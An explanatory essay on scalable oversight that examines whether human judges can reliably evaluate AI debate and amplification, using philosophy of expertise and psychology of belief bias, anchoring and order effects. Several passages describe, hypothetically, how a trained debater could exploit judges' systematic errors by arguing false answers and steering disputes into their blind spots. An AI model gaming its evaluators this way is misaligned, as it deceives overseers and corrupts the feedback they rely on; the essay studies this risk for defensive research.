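# Whether human judges can reliably evaluate AI arguments and outputs

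## What debate and amplification ask of a human judge

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two of its best-known methods, debate and amplification, date from 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, normally a person, decides which is right. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones they can answer with AI help, and developers train a model on the result. Both methods use human judgments as training data, so both depend on how good those judgments are. Psychologists have documented for decades how people misjudge evidence and arguments, but whether people are still good enough judges depends on what the methods require of them.

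### Training on human ratings

Some AI systems learn from a score that a computer can work out by itself, as when a Go program learns from wins and losses. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call this an algorithmic training signal and point out that most useful tasks lack one. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, add that nobody can write human preferences down as a set of rules, partly because those preferences are so entangled with facts about the world. But people can often tell whether one particular case is better or worse than another, so developers ask them to make these comparisons.

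The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states the assumption that makes RLHF attractive, which is that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it for many tasks. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a person who could not steer a robot through a backflip but can still see whether it landed one.

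Problems start when raters cannot check an output. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. The effects of other outputs, such as an economic policy or a new gene in an ecosystem, take years to appear. In these cases, raters can only reward what looks right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models merely to sound truthful. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because, as Irving and Askell note, a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from which answers people say are best.

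They also list reasons why a person's direct answer to a question can be wrong. People judge quickly and with bias. They may lack the necessary knowledge, such as the medicine and law needed to decide whether an injury amounts to malpractice. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, need more thinking than one person can do. And sometimes the correct answer depends on the customs of a community the person does not belong to. In their view, the answer worth training on is the one the person would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time, and someone to point out their biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Debate is an attempt to approximate it with a real person and a short transcript.

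### Debate

In the original proposal, by Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, two AI debaters receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks as the winner the debater who said the most true and useful things. One debater's win is the other's loss, so developers can train the system by having it play against itself, as they do with Go programs. After training, the system can give its opening answer without running the debate. People do not have to judge every training debate, because a model that predicts their verdicts can judge most of them.

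Irving and Askell illustrate the procedure with an assistant that helps someone choose a holiday. The judge is the traveller, who has a feel for which destinations are appealing but knows little about the practical details. One debater, Red, proposes Alaska, and the other, Blue, proposes Bali. If the traveller could reliably choose between the two, the debate could end there. But Red objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Blue replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Red has no answer, and Bali wins.

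A judge who stopped the debate before the passport came up might have thought Bali was obviously right, but for the wrong reasons. A judge who stopped just after that would have thought Alaska was obviously right. Irving and colleagues therefore end the debate when a debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels sure.

The debate could have gone differently. Red might have said that Bali is too hot, and Blue that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. Red might then have said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Blue that it is January. All the possible exchanges form a tree, and one debate follows a single path through it. If Red is good at predicting which lines of argument will win, its choosing the passport line and losing is evidence that the other lines would have lost too. The judge therefore learns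 something about a tree far too large to read. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur who watches two Go professionals play once. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can count the score, and the winner is probably the better player. They support the idea with a model from complexity theory in which a judge of limited ability can settle questions much harder than any they could answer alone.

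AI debate differs from a school or courtroom debate. The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, though experimenters usually assign one debater a false answer to see whether it can win. A debater also has to refute only one of the opponent's points. The rule is needed to keep debates short, but judges may find it unnatural. Irving and colleagues imagine a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point that turns out to be misleading. The judge should rule against that debater, but may be tempted to go on believing the convincing point. Judges should also reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard to settle, if the debater can defend the admission.

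The debate proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Its proposers say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. The claim is as much about the judge as the debaters, since a refutation works only if the judge accepts it.

### Consultancy, amplification and recursive reward modelling

Researchers usually measure what the second debater contributes by comparing debate with consultancy. In the version that Michael and colleagues describe, the judge questions one expert, the consultant, who has read material the judge cannot see. The consultant argues for one of two answers, and that answer has an even chance of being wrong. The judge does not know whether it is wrong, and decides when to stop and how much to believe. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge sees as much argument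 per round as in debate. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where a person also deals with one adviser they cannot fully trust. But an ordinary model may well be right more than half the time, and is not assigned the wrong answer in half its conversations, so debate could work better than consultancy without working better than asking a fairly honest model.

In amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, a person, H, answers questions with the help of a model, X, rather than judging between opponents. H asks X a series of useful subquestions, reading each reply before asking the next, and then composes an answer to the original question. X then learns to give that answer directly. X's answers are random at first, so H does all the work and X learns only the simple answers. Once X can handle those, H can break slightly harder questions into simple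 pieces, X learns the results, and the process repeats with harder questions. To decide which of two transit designs is better, H might ask about cost, usefulness and possible risks, and each of these can be divided further, as cost can into construction and maintenance. The key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of X does better than one copy alone, though even a ten per cent improvement would give X something to learn from. The standard for a good answer comes entirely from how H chooses the subquestions and weighs the replies, so if H habitually gives cost too much weight, X learns to do the same.

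Recursive reward modelling, from Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, applies the same idea to ratings. Developers train a first agent on a person's unaided ratings. That agent then helps the person rate a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, reading every draft would take the person too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the assistants also learned them from human ratings. The person's share of the work shrinks with every round, but they must still make sure the list of things to check is complete, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody rates.

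### The argument in five premises

These proposals share the argument that training on human verdicts will reward true answers, even to questions the judge could not have answered alone. None of them lists all its assumptions about people in one place, so the version of the argument below is a reconstruction.

1. A false answer has a flaw that an able opponent can find and show briefly.
2. A judge who lacks the facts recognises the flaw once the opponent has shown it.
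3. A judge who holds a prior view, or who expects the machine to be right, still follows the better argument.
4. The errors that remain do not favour falsehood consistently enough for a trained system to learn to use them.
5. For amplification, hard questions split into parts that people judge correctly, and small errors do not build up.

The argument also assumes that the debaters are about equally strong and that training produces skilled ones. Both assumptions are about the machines, and if either is false, debate could fail even with perfect judges.

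Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater names the first faulty lemma, the other defends it, and they narrow the dispute to a single inference. This works if the mistake is in a specific step. It is less clear whether it works when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence together, because a debate follows one line of evidence at a time. Irving and colleagues raised this concern at the outset, and it persists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on handing safety research over to AI, concludes that debate and recursive reward modelling may fail because neither has a good way to combine correlated evidence. It applies this concern to whole bodies of research, where combining the evidence badly could lead developers to deploy a misaligned system.

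If the debaters in the proof example narrow their dispute to one inference, the judge may have to decide whether a statement about "left adjoints" follows from three others without knowing what a left adjoint is. In principle, the judge can do this from the form of the reasoning alone. Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy. They ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw, and they worry that in a debate of a hundred statements, a judge might be able to hold only three in mind at once. So the second premise can fail even for a fair-minded judge who is trying hard.

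The third premise concerns judges who do not start out neutral. People show belief bias, rating an argument by whether it fits what they already believe rather than by whether it is valid. A judge who already accepts a false opening statement may therefore keep believing it despite any rebuttal. Irving and Askell suspect that debate would improve the verdicts of people above some threshold of ability and worsen those of people below it. Judges may also defer to the machine, accepting an answer because the machine gave it, without assessing the reasons. Deference cannot pick a winner in a debate, because the two machines disagree, but it can decide the outcome in amplification, where nobody disputes the answers the person receives.

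Judges will make mistakes however these questions turn out, so the fourth premise matters a great deal. Suppose that judges pick the true answer in 80 per cent of debates. If the other 20 per cent are random errors, telling the truth is the best strategy in every debate, and a system trained to win will learn to do it. Now suppose that the errors are systematic, and the 20 per cent are exactly the debates in which the false side used a certain kind of argument. The system will learn to use that kind of argument everywhere, and the judges' accuracy will fall. Accuracy measured before training is the same in both cases. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes a related point about research tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. It argues that direct training on human feedback is not sufficient for these tasks, because approval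 does not indicate correctness.

The fifth premise has two halves. The first is that people can split up hard questions. In support, Christiano and colleagues point out that human organisations often outperform individuals, but they acknowledge that their own experiments do not test this claim, because a hand-written algorithm took the person's place. The second half concerns how errors accumulate. If an answer depends on twenty parts, and a person has an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each one right, all twenty will be right only about 36 per cent of the time. Real questions may be less fragile, since many answers survive a mistake in one part. Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger ones in the next, or whether training can dampen them. They suggest that if the errors stay bounded, one can argue for trusting the whole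 chain of agents roughly as in a proof by induction, using each trustworthy agent to establish that the next is trustworthy.

Amplification in its basic form also requires more of the person than debate does. A debate judge only has to recognise a flaw that the opponent looks for, whereas in amplification, as Irving and colleagues observe, the person must also think of the question that would expose it.

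In 2026 Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, restated the difficulty for current systems. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal and the 2019 paper with Askell, is one of them. Human judgements, they argue, now enter at every stage of alignment training, from choosing the data to auditing the finished system and watching it work, yet researchers have hardly examined the psychology of those judgements. They name five bottlenecks that hold such supervision back:

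- people's judgements are biased and shift with the context
- people hold different values and dispute them
- people can attend to only so much, and review only so many outputs
- people have trouble with counterfactual reasoning, that is, with working out what would have happened otherwise
- people can verify only what their own expertise covers

Most of these are relevant to the premises above. Limited expertise restricts what a judge can verify, which threatens the second premise, as does limited attention when debates run long. Bias is relevant to the third and fourth. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a companion workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, gives the example of people changing their preference between two options because of an irrelevant third one, and says that such distortions already contaminate the feedback used to train commercial systems.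 Limited counterfactual reasoning matters wherever a judge has to work out what would have happened under the rejected answer, as the traveller does in choosing between Alaska and Bali. Contested values fit the premises least well, because all five assume that there is a right answer for the judge to find.

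## What it means for a judge to be reliable

A reliable judge could be one who usually picks the right answer, one who knows when they are likely to be wrong, or one whose mistakes a trained debater cannot exploit. A judge can have one of these qualities without the others, and most experiments measure only how often judges are right.

### Accuracy, calibration and kinds of error

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. It depends on the questions and the debaters as well as the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges of debates and consultancies gave 161 wrong verdicts out of 953, an accuracy of 83 per cent. The researchers reviewed the wrong verdicts and attributed most of those in debates to the debater with the correct answer, who had often picked poor quotations to support it. Better debaters would therefore have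 raised accuracy even with the same judges.

A judge is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated judge reports being 80 per cent sure in a hundred debates, they are right in about eighty of them. Someone who tosses a coin and reports 50 per cent confidence is also perfectly calibrated, but their judgments are useless. The Brier score, which the same experiment used, reflects both accuracy and calibration. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the judge gave to an answer and o is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. The coin-tosser scores 0.25. A judge who is right 80 per cent of the time and reports 80 per cent confidence scores 0.16, while an equally accurate judge who always claims to be certain scores 0.20.

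Calibration matters because developers can act on a judge's doubts. Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes giving up as "our most powerful intervention", meaning that if people cannot judge some type of question, developers can stop AI systems from pretending to answer it. This requires people to notice when they cannot judge a question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) offers some evidence that they do. It reports that the verdicts people gave with high confidence after a debate were more reliable than the rest.

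Random errors have nothing to do with how either side argued, so they cancel out over many judgements. In the 2024 experiment, for example, 4 per cent of the wrong debate verdicts came from judges who had meant to choose the other answer. Systematic errors go in the same direction each time, so the same judge would repeat them in a similar case, and other people would probably make them too. A majority vote among several judges removes random errors but can entrench systematic ones.

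Repeated checking has the same problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which studies a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, states its guarantees in terms of two rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these are 10 and 5 per cent, a false claim gets through one round at most 15 per cent of the time, and through three independent rounds at most about 0.3 per cent of the time. But if the person's errors all come from one kind of check that they always get wrong, more rounds cannot bring the total below about 5 per cent, and training can reward a system for making claims that require that check.

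Truth advantage is the extent to which a true position wins more often than a false one argued with equal skill. Suppose a consultant persuades the judge 80 per cent of the time when arguing for the true answer and 60 per cent of the time when arguing for the false one. If each case is equally common, the judge is right only 60 per cent of the time. But a system trained to persuade, and free to choose its answer, would still learn to choose the true one, because it succeeds 20 percentage points more often. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) similarly scores oversight methods by how far they favour truth-telling over deception. For training, a modest truth advantage on every kind of question is more useful than high overall accuracy that fails on some kinds.

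### A judge who is right 85 per cent of the time

Imagine a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time on nine tenths of the types of question that come up. On the remaining tenth, which might be questions about statistics, the judge prefers the false answer 60 per cent of the time. If all the types are equally common, the judge's average accuracy is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85.

An experimenter who tested this judge on a fair mixture of questions would report 85 per cent and might well be pleased.

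Suppose that developers train debaters against the judge. A debater cannot choose the opening question, but it can strongly influence what the dispute becomes about. An argument over whether a drug is safe can turn into one about chemistry, the manufacturer's honesty or the statistics of a trial. If the false side can always steer the dispute into the tenth that the judge handles badly, the judge's accuracy falls from 85 to 40 per cent, even though the judge is no worse at anything than before. Calibration does not help either, because a judge who always reported 85 per cent confidence was perfectly calibrated on the original mixture but is now badly overconfident.

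An honest opponent would try to steer disputes away from the bad tenth. If a share s of disputes ends up there, accuracy is 0.9 − 0.5s, which is 65 per cent when s is one half and falls below 50 per cent only when s exceeds four fifths. But a trained system does not have to treat all questions alike. It can argue for the false answer where it can force the dispute into the bad tenth, since the false answer wins 60 per cent of the time there, and tell the truth elsewhere. Where debaters choose their own answers, both might learn to give the same false one, and neither would then refute it.

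A judge's accuracy on everyday questions may be a poor predictor of their accuracy on the questions that trained debaters ask them to decide. Debaters might concentrate on strange questions that hardly anyone asks, and a judge who is almost never wrong in ordinary life could be wrong about most of those. Developers can record the questions that come up in debates, but the recordings won't include the correct answers, and the questions will change as the debaters improve.

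In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) sketch how a developer might one day argue that an AI research agent trained by debate is safe. One of the argument's main assumptions is that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough over the relevant distribution of questions that people judge. Given the example above, this has to be the distribution that debate produces. They make the assumption easier to satisfy by limiting the agent to research questions on which they expect people to have less systematic bias, and by choosing a setting where a small share of mistakes does little harm. Even with these limits, it is still necessary to find out where judges go wrong.

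### The threshold model

Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. An honest debater helps judges who are biased but willing to adjust once the bias is pointed out, and judges who can check facts but do not know where to look. But other judges may enjoy hearing their bias confirmed, or refuse to listen to arguments that their evidence is misleading. The best strategy with such judges is to confirm the bias, so training makes the debates more biased than the judges were. This is why Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability.

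They call the model "only intuition" and give reasons why it could fail. The region between clearly good and clearly bad judges might be very large. The threshold might also vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. They also do not know which side of the threshold people are on, if there is one.

A judge who is right 85 per cent of the time overall may still be unreliable on some types of question. In the simplest case, training rewards the true answer on types where the judge is right more than 50 per cent of the time, and the false answer on types where the judge is right less often than that. If this judge is well above 50 per cent on nine types in ten and below it on the tenth, whether the person is a strong judge depends on the type of question. The 50 per cent threshold is itself only a rough guide, because training changes the arguments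 as well as which answer the AI gives. A judge who is right 70 per cent of the time against clumsy false arguments may be right only 45 per cent of the time against skilled ones.

### Can a novice choose between experts?

Philosophers have long asked how someone without expertise can tell which expert to believe. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a person can distinguish a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the problem its modern form. A novice hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinions on the subject that they feel entitled to use. Can they be justified in believing one expert over the other while remaining a novice? The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's reliance on experts blind. Goldman thinks this is too pessimistic, and lists five sources of evidence that a novice might have:

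- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two experts by third parties, including formal credentials
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

An expert's argument can justify a novice's belief directly or indirectly. The justification is direct if the novice can see that the premises are true and support the conclusion. This is rare, because experts argue largely from what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only people with the relevant expertise can assess. Otherwise, the novice can judge by how the experts perform, which gives indirect justification. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, the novice can infer that the first probably knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman warns that this inference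 is delicate, since a well-coached witness can also seem quick and well informed.

Debate is meant to give the judge both direct and indirect grounds for a verdict. Once the debaters have narrowed their dispute to a single step, the judge may be able to see directly that the step is wrong. The judge accepts the rest of the argument indirectly, on the grounds that an able opponent would have attacked any flaw in it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* advises developers to check whether a judge uses a critique to verify something or takes it as testimony, which again means trusting an expert.

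The indirect inference also works differently when the debaters are two copies of one model. Goldman's novice infers that the better performer knows more, but the copies know the same things. If one consistently argues better, the likeliest reason is that its position is easier to argue for. This is evidence of truth only if there is a truth advantage, so the judge cannot use it to establish that there is one. Most of Goldman's other sources do not separate the copies either:

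| Source of evidence | What it offers a judge of two copies |
|---|---|
| Arguments | The main evidence for choosing between them |
| Agreement from others | Further copies can add their opinions, but they are likely to share the same mistakes |
| Appraisals and credentials | Test results apply equally to both |
| Interests and biases | Both have the same incentive, which is to win |
| Track record | Both have the same one |

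Goldman uses probability theory to explain why agreement can be worth so little. Suppose experts X and Y both believe a hypothesis H. The strength of their joint testimony is the product of two ratios:

A judge's belief in a claim H is evidence for H if the judge is more likely to believe H when it is true than when it is false. When two judges, X and Y, both believe H, the strength of their combined evidence is the likelihood ratio [P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]. The first factor measures the evidence from X's belief, and the second measures what Y's agreement adds. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when H is false as when it is true, the second factor is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence.

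If Y follows a guru, X, and agrees with X whether or not X is right, the second ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind this argument is not true in general and that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A second copy of a model may add something, because its agreement makes it less likely that the first copy made a random error. But if both copies have the same blind spot, they will agree just as readily when the claim is false.

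Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence. Ordinary people in 2000 could not tell whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Novices can therefore verify that someone predicts correctly without learning how they do it. A judge cannot use a track record to decide which of two identical debaters to believe, but could use one to learn how often the winners of past debates turned out to be right, and so how far to trust debate on similar questions.

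Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that novices cannot use these sources as Goldman hopes. A novice can't tell whether scientists agree for good reasons without knowing how much scientists in that field ought to rely on each other. Track records pose a similar problem, since a driver can tell that new brake pads work but not whether the mechanic was right that the old ones needed replacing. When novices judge by arguments, Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. In his view, people use Goldman's criteria to extend the trust they already have to new people and claims. Someone who trusts the wrong institutions will apply the same criteria just as carefully and reach the wrong answer.

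Levy's examples are long-running public disputes, such as those over climate change, and he notes that disputes a novice could easily settle do not tend to last. A debate about a new question has not been selected in this way, and its rules can give both sides equal skill and require them to narrow their disagreement to something the judge can check. The judge is then better placed than someone watching two pundits on television. But training may bring the selection back, because a debater that learns to win when defending a false answer will steer toward disputes that novices cannot settle. Goldman's conclusion, "a cause for neither elation nor gloom", fits debate fairly well. A novice's verdict can be justified, but this depends heavily on which point the debaters end up disputing.

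### Measuring judges on questions nobody can check

Debate is meant for questions that have no other source of truth, so nobody can tell whether the right side won. Irving and Askell propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. They list nine things to look for in a test task:

1. The experimenters know the true answer independently of the debate.
2. The false answer is plausible, and the judge does not know the answer in advance.
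3. The debaters know more than the judge.
4. A full proof of the answer would not fit within the length of the debate.
5. The judge can check some facts. Nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss that only the debaters saw.
6. Debaters do not give themselves away when they lie, for example by their tone of voice or by taking longer to reply.
7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for statistically significant results.
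8. Optionally, the task involves a known bias, so that experimenters can see whether debate reduces or amplifies it.
9. Ideally, the task resembles the real questions that people would want AI to answer.

"AI Safety via Debate" describes a game in which two people see a picture of a cat or a dog and argue over which it is. The judge sees none of the picture until the end, when each debater may reveal a single pixel. In informal play, the honest player usually won by forcing the liar to make claims about smaller and smaller regions. The game meets most of the criteria, but a judge can ruin it by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, because the liar has to invent details that the honest player can simply see. An AI system might invent them just as easily, so the honest player's success might not carry over to debates between AI systems.

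More realistic tasks have other problems. A debate between two experts with a lay judge is closer to the intended use, but experts are expensive and may have no practice in lying consistently. *NYU code debates update postmortem* describes an attempt to have AI systems argue over which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with people who had no programming experience as judges. The researchers dropped the project in that form after two pilots.

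The debaters' skill matters as much as the task. Irving and Askell want to know whether honesty is the winning strategy, but if the debaters are unpractised, the honest ones might win only because their opponents lie badly. Experimenters would have to train the debaters before measuring the judges, and even then they could not rule out a better strategy that no debater had found. Irving and Askell worry mainly about this kind of error, in which a method that does not work appears to succeed. They have more confidence in comparisons, since a finding that one form of debate beats another may hold for future systems even if the accuracy figures do not.

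Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed another approach, which she called sandwiching, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get judgements from the model that are as good as the more capable group's, without that group's help. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on debate research, describes sandwiching as the dominant way to test oversight.

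*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes the procedure in more detail and reports a trial of a simplified version. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only good medical advice. They may question it, retrain it or set up debates, but they may not consult a clinician or the medical literature. Clinicians examine the model's advice only after the non-experts are convinced that they have succeeded, and compare it with that of a model trained under the clinicians' own supervision. If it falls short, the researchers revise the method and start again. The aim is a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, so that experts are no longer needed.

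Sandwiching tests both whether non-experts succeed and whether they know when they have succeeded. Its weakness is that it needs experts who are better than the model, and a model may become better than everyone at a task. Cotra sees no particular reason why a method that has worked in several fields, and for people of several levels of ability, would stop working when the model goes from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. One reader of her essay was less hopeful, and compared the problem to one that business owners and lawyers have faced for centuries. The owner knows what they want and the lawyer knows the law, but the reader would expect an owner who was also a legal expert to get a much better contract.

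Cotra's extrapolation is reasonable for small steps if the judges' errors stay about the same. But a slightly better model might also find weaknesses in its judges that the previous model missed, and no expert would be left to notice them.

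## What psychology shows about how people assess claims and arguments

Psychologists have spent decades testing how people judge arguments, evidence and honesty, mostly with material written by other people and no AI involved. In many of these experiments the researchers knew the right answer, so they could measure how often people erred and whether their errors tended in one direction. Developers would want to know the same about a debate judge, because AI systems can learn in training to exploit errors that consistently favor one kind of answer. The evidence is not all discouraging, and some famous results look different after later tests.

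### Arguments for things people already believe

Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because one already believes its conclusion. Psychologists usually study it with syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion. For example, if nothing addictive is cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, then some cigarettes are not addictive, a conclusion most people think is false. The same premises don't imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although everyone knows that is true.

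Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students four problems of this kind, mostly hidden in short passages that read like news articles. The students had to assume the passage was true and say whether a conclusion necessarily followed. The researchers repeated the experiment with 64 students and with 32, changing the wording and layout to rule out other explanations. The table gives the percentage of students who accepted each kind of conclusion.

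| Conclusion | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid but unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid but believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid and unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |

Students accepted more valid conclusions than invalid ones, so logic did matter. But when logic and belief conflicted, they were right only 27 per cent of the time in the first experiment, 48 per cent in the second and 43 per cent in the third, all below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The instructions in the third experiment stressed twice that students should answer yes only if the conclusion followed, but belief still affected their answers.

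The students' explanations suggest where an opponent could help. In the second experiment, 48 students explained their answers. On the valid but unbelievable problem, 24 of the 25 who mentioned both premises answered correctly, compared with 5 of the other 23. Looking at the premises could have helped students overcome their disbelief, though Evans and colleagues warn that students may have made up some explanations afterwards to justify their answers. On the invalid but believable problem, students who mentioned both premises did no better than the rest. Of these 17 students, 13 wrongly accepted the conclusion, compared with 19 of the other 31. One explanation the researchers consider is that people check an argument when they dislike its conclusion and accept it without checking when they agree. A debater attacking a false but plausible claim would therefore have to show the judge that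 the premises could be true and the conclusion false, rather than only point to the right step.

Belief bias in judging syllogisms has replicated many times, but few disputes depend on strict logical validity. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, tested everyday political arguments instead. They asked 152 Americans how strongly they believed eight claims on subjects such as abortion and gun control, and then to rate the quality of one 75-word argument about each. Some arguments gave good evidence, some included a point against their own conclusion, and some relied on the word of a politician or celebrity.

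On a six-point scale, people rated the good arguments 1.45 points above the appeals to authority. Moving from one end of the belief scale to the other changed the ratings by 1.95 points. In an earlier experiment with the same task, Deans-Browne and Singmann found that belief affected ratings about two and a half times as much as quality did. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, found the same kind of bias among 840 British adults who rated arguments about immigration.

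These comparisons depend partly on how bad the bad arguments are and how extreme the readers' views are. In the 2024 experiment, each step along the seven-point belief scale raised the rating of a supporting argument by about 0.30 points and lowered that of an opposing argument by about 0.35. If neutral readers rate both sides alike, someone one step from neutral favours their own side by about 0.65 points, someone two steps away by 1.3, and someone at the end of the scale by 1.95. Good arguments were rated 1.45 points higher than appeals to authority, so only readers at the end of the scale would prefer an appeal to authority for their own side to a good argument against it. If the difference in quality were small enough, even readers with moderate opinions would prefer the worse argument for their own side.

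Deans-Browne and colleagues also found that belief shifted the ratings of good and bad arguments by about the same amount. People with strong views could still tell a good argument from a bad one when both were on the same side. But a debate judge has to compare arguments on opposite sides, where belief raises the rating of one relative to the other.

People were also surprisingly tolerant of inconsistency. They rated arguments that contained evidence against their own conclusions midway through 0.66 points higher than appeals to authority. Some readers may have taken the contrary evidence as a sign of fairness, although the researchers had not written the arguments to look balanced. In a debate, an opponent would have a strong reason to point out such a passage.

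### Mixed evidence

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Biased assimilation is one form of it, in which people take evidence that supports their view at face value and find fault with evidence against it. In the classic 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper chose 48 Stanford students with firm views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it did not. The students first saw only the results, then the methods, criticisms and replies. The researchers varied the order of the studies and which method went with which finding, so neither finding always had the better method.

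Supporters of the death penalty rated a study that found it deterred crime as better conducted than a study that found it did not, by 3.1 points on a scale from −8 to 8. Opponents rated the second study as better conducted, by 1.8 points. Both groups also said the evidence as a whole had strengthened their original opinions. Many people have concluded from this that balanced evidence drives people further apart.

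Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online with 118 people and found the same pattern, with even larger reported changes of opinion. But they argue that the original design could not support the usual conclusion, because every student read the same mixture of evidence for and against deterrence, so the study could not isolate the effect of either kind. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people different amounts of evidence on each side, both supporters and opponents moved towards the side the evidence favoured.

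A second problem is that the 1979 study used students' own estimates of how much their opinions had changed. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a paper on disputes over violent video games, notes that later experiments found polarisation in such estimates but not in opinions measured before and after. If anything, the measured opinions moved closer together. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people sometimes become more extreme after seeing mixed evidence, but not often.

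People rate evidence in a biased way but still respond to it. Someone can call a study weak and still become a little less sure of their view. This suggests that what a debate judge is asked to report matters. A judge who says which debater argued better may mostly be expressing a prior opinion, while the change in how likely they think each answer is could depend more on the arguments. However, a judge who starts out almost certain of a false answer can move toward the right one and still give the wrong verdict.

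### First numbers, last words and repetition

Some errors come from how people encounter information and have little to do with what they believe. In anchoring, people's estimates shift toward a number they have just considered. *The Anchoring Effect in Study Time Allocation* describes the best-known demonstration, in which Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below a number from a wheel of fortune, and then asked for an exact estimate. People who saw 65 guessed about 45 per cent on average, well above those who saw 10. One explanation is that people consider whether the number could be right, which brings to mind facts that fit it.

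Anchoring also affects experienced professionals. *The debiasing paradox*, a 2026 paper on courts in China and the United States, describes experiments in which dice rolls influenced the sentences judges proposed. Prosecutors' recommendations also influenced sentences, even when judges had consciously dismissed them as one side's opening position. A meta-analysis of 45 experiments on legal decisions found that relevant anchors had larger effects than irrelevant ones. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because a prosecutor's recommendation, unlike a dice roll, can contain information about the case. In a debate about a quantity, such as the cost of a project or the probability of an accident, the debater who names a number first could benefit from anchoring. Anchoring has less influence when the judge of a debate chooses between two stated answers, although it could still affect any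 probability the judge reports.

An order effect occurs when a judge's verdict depends on the order in which the evidence is presented. In Hogarth and Einhorn's 1992 model, people who update after every item adjust their current belief, and adjust it more when it has further to move in the direction the evidence supports. Suppose a judge starts at 50 per cent, a supporting argument closes half the distance to certainty, and an equally strong opposing argument halves the judge's belief. If the supporting argument comes first, the judge goes up to 75 per cent and then down to 37.5. If it comes second, the judge goes down to 25 per cent and then up to 62.5. The same two arguments lead to opposite verdicts, each favouring the argument presented last.

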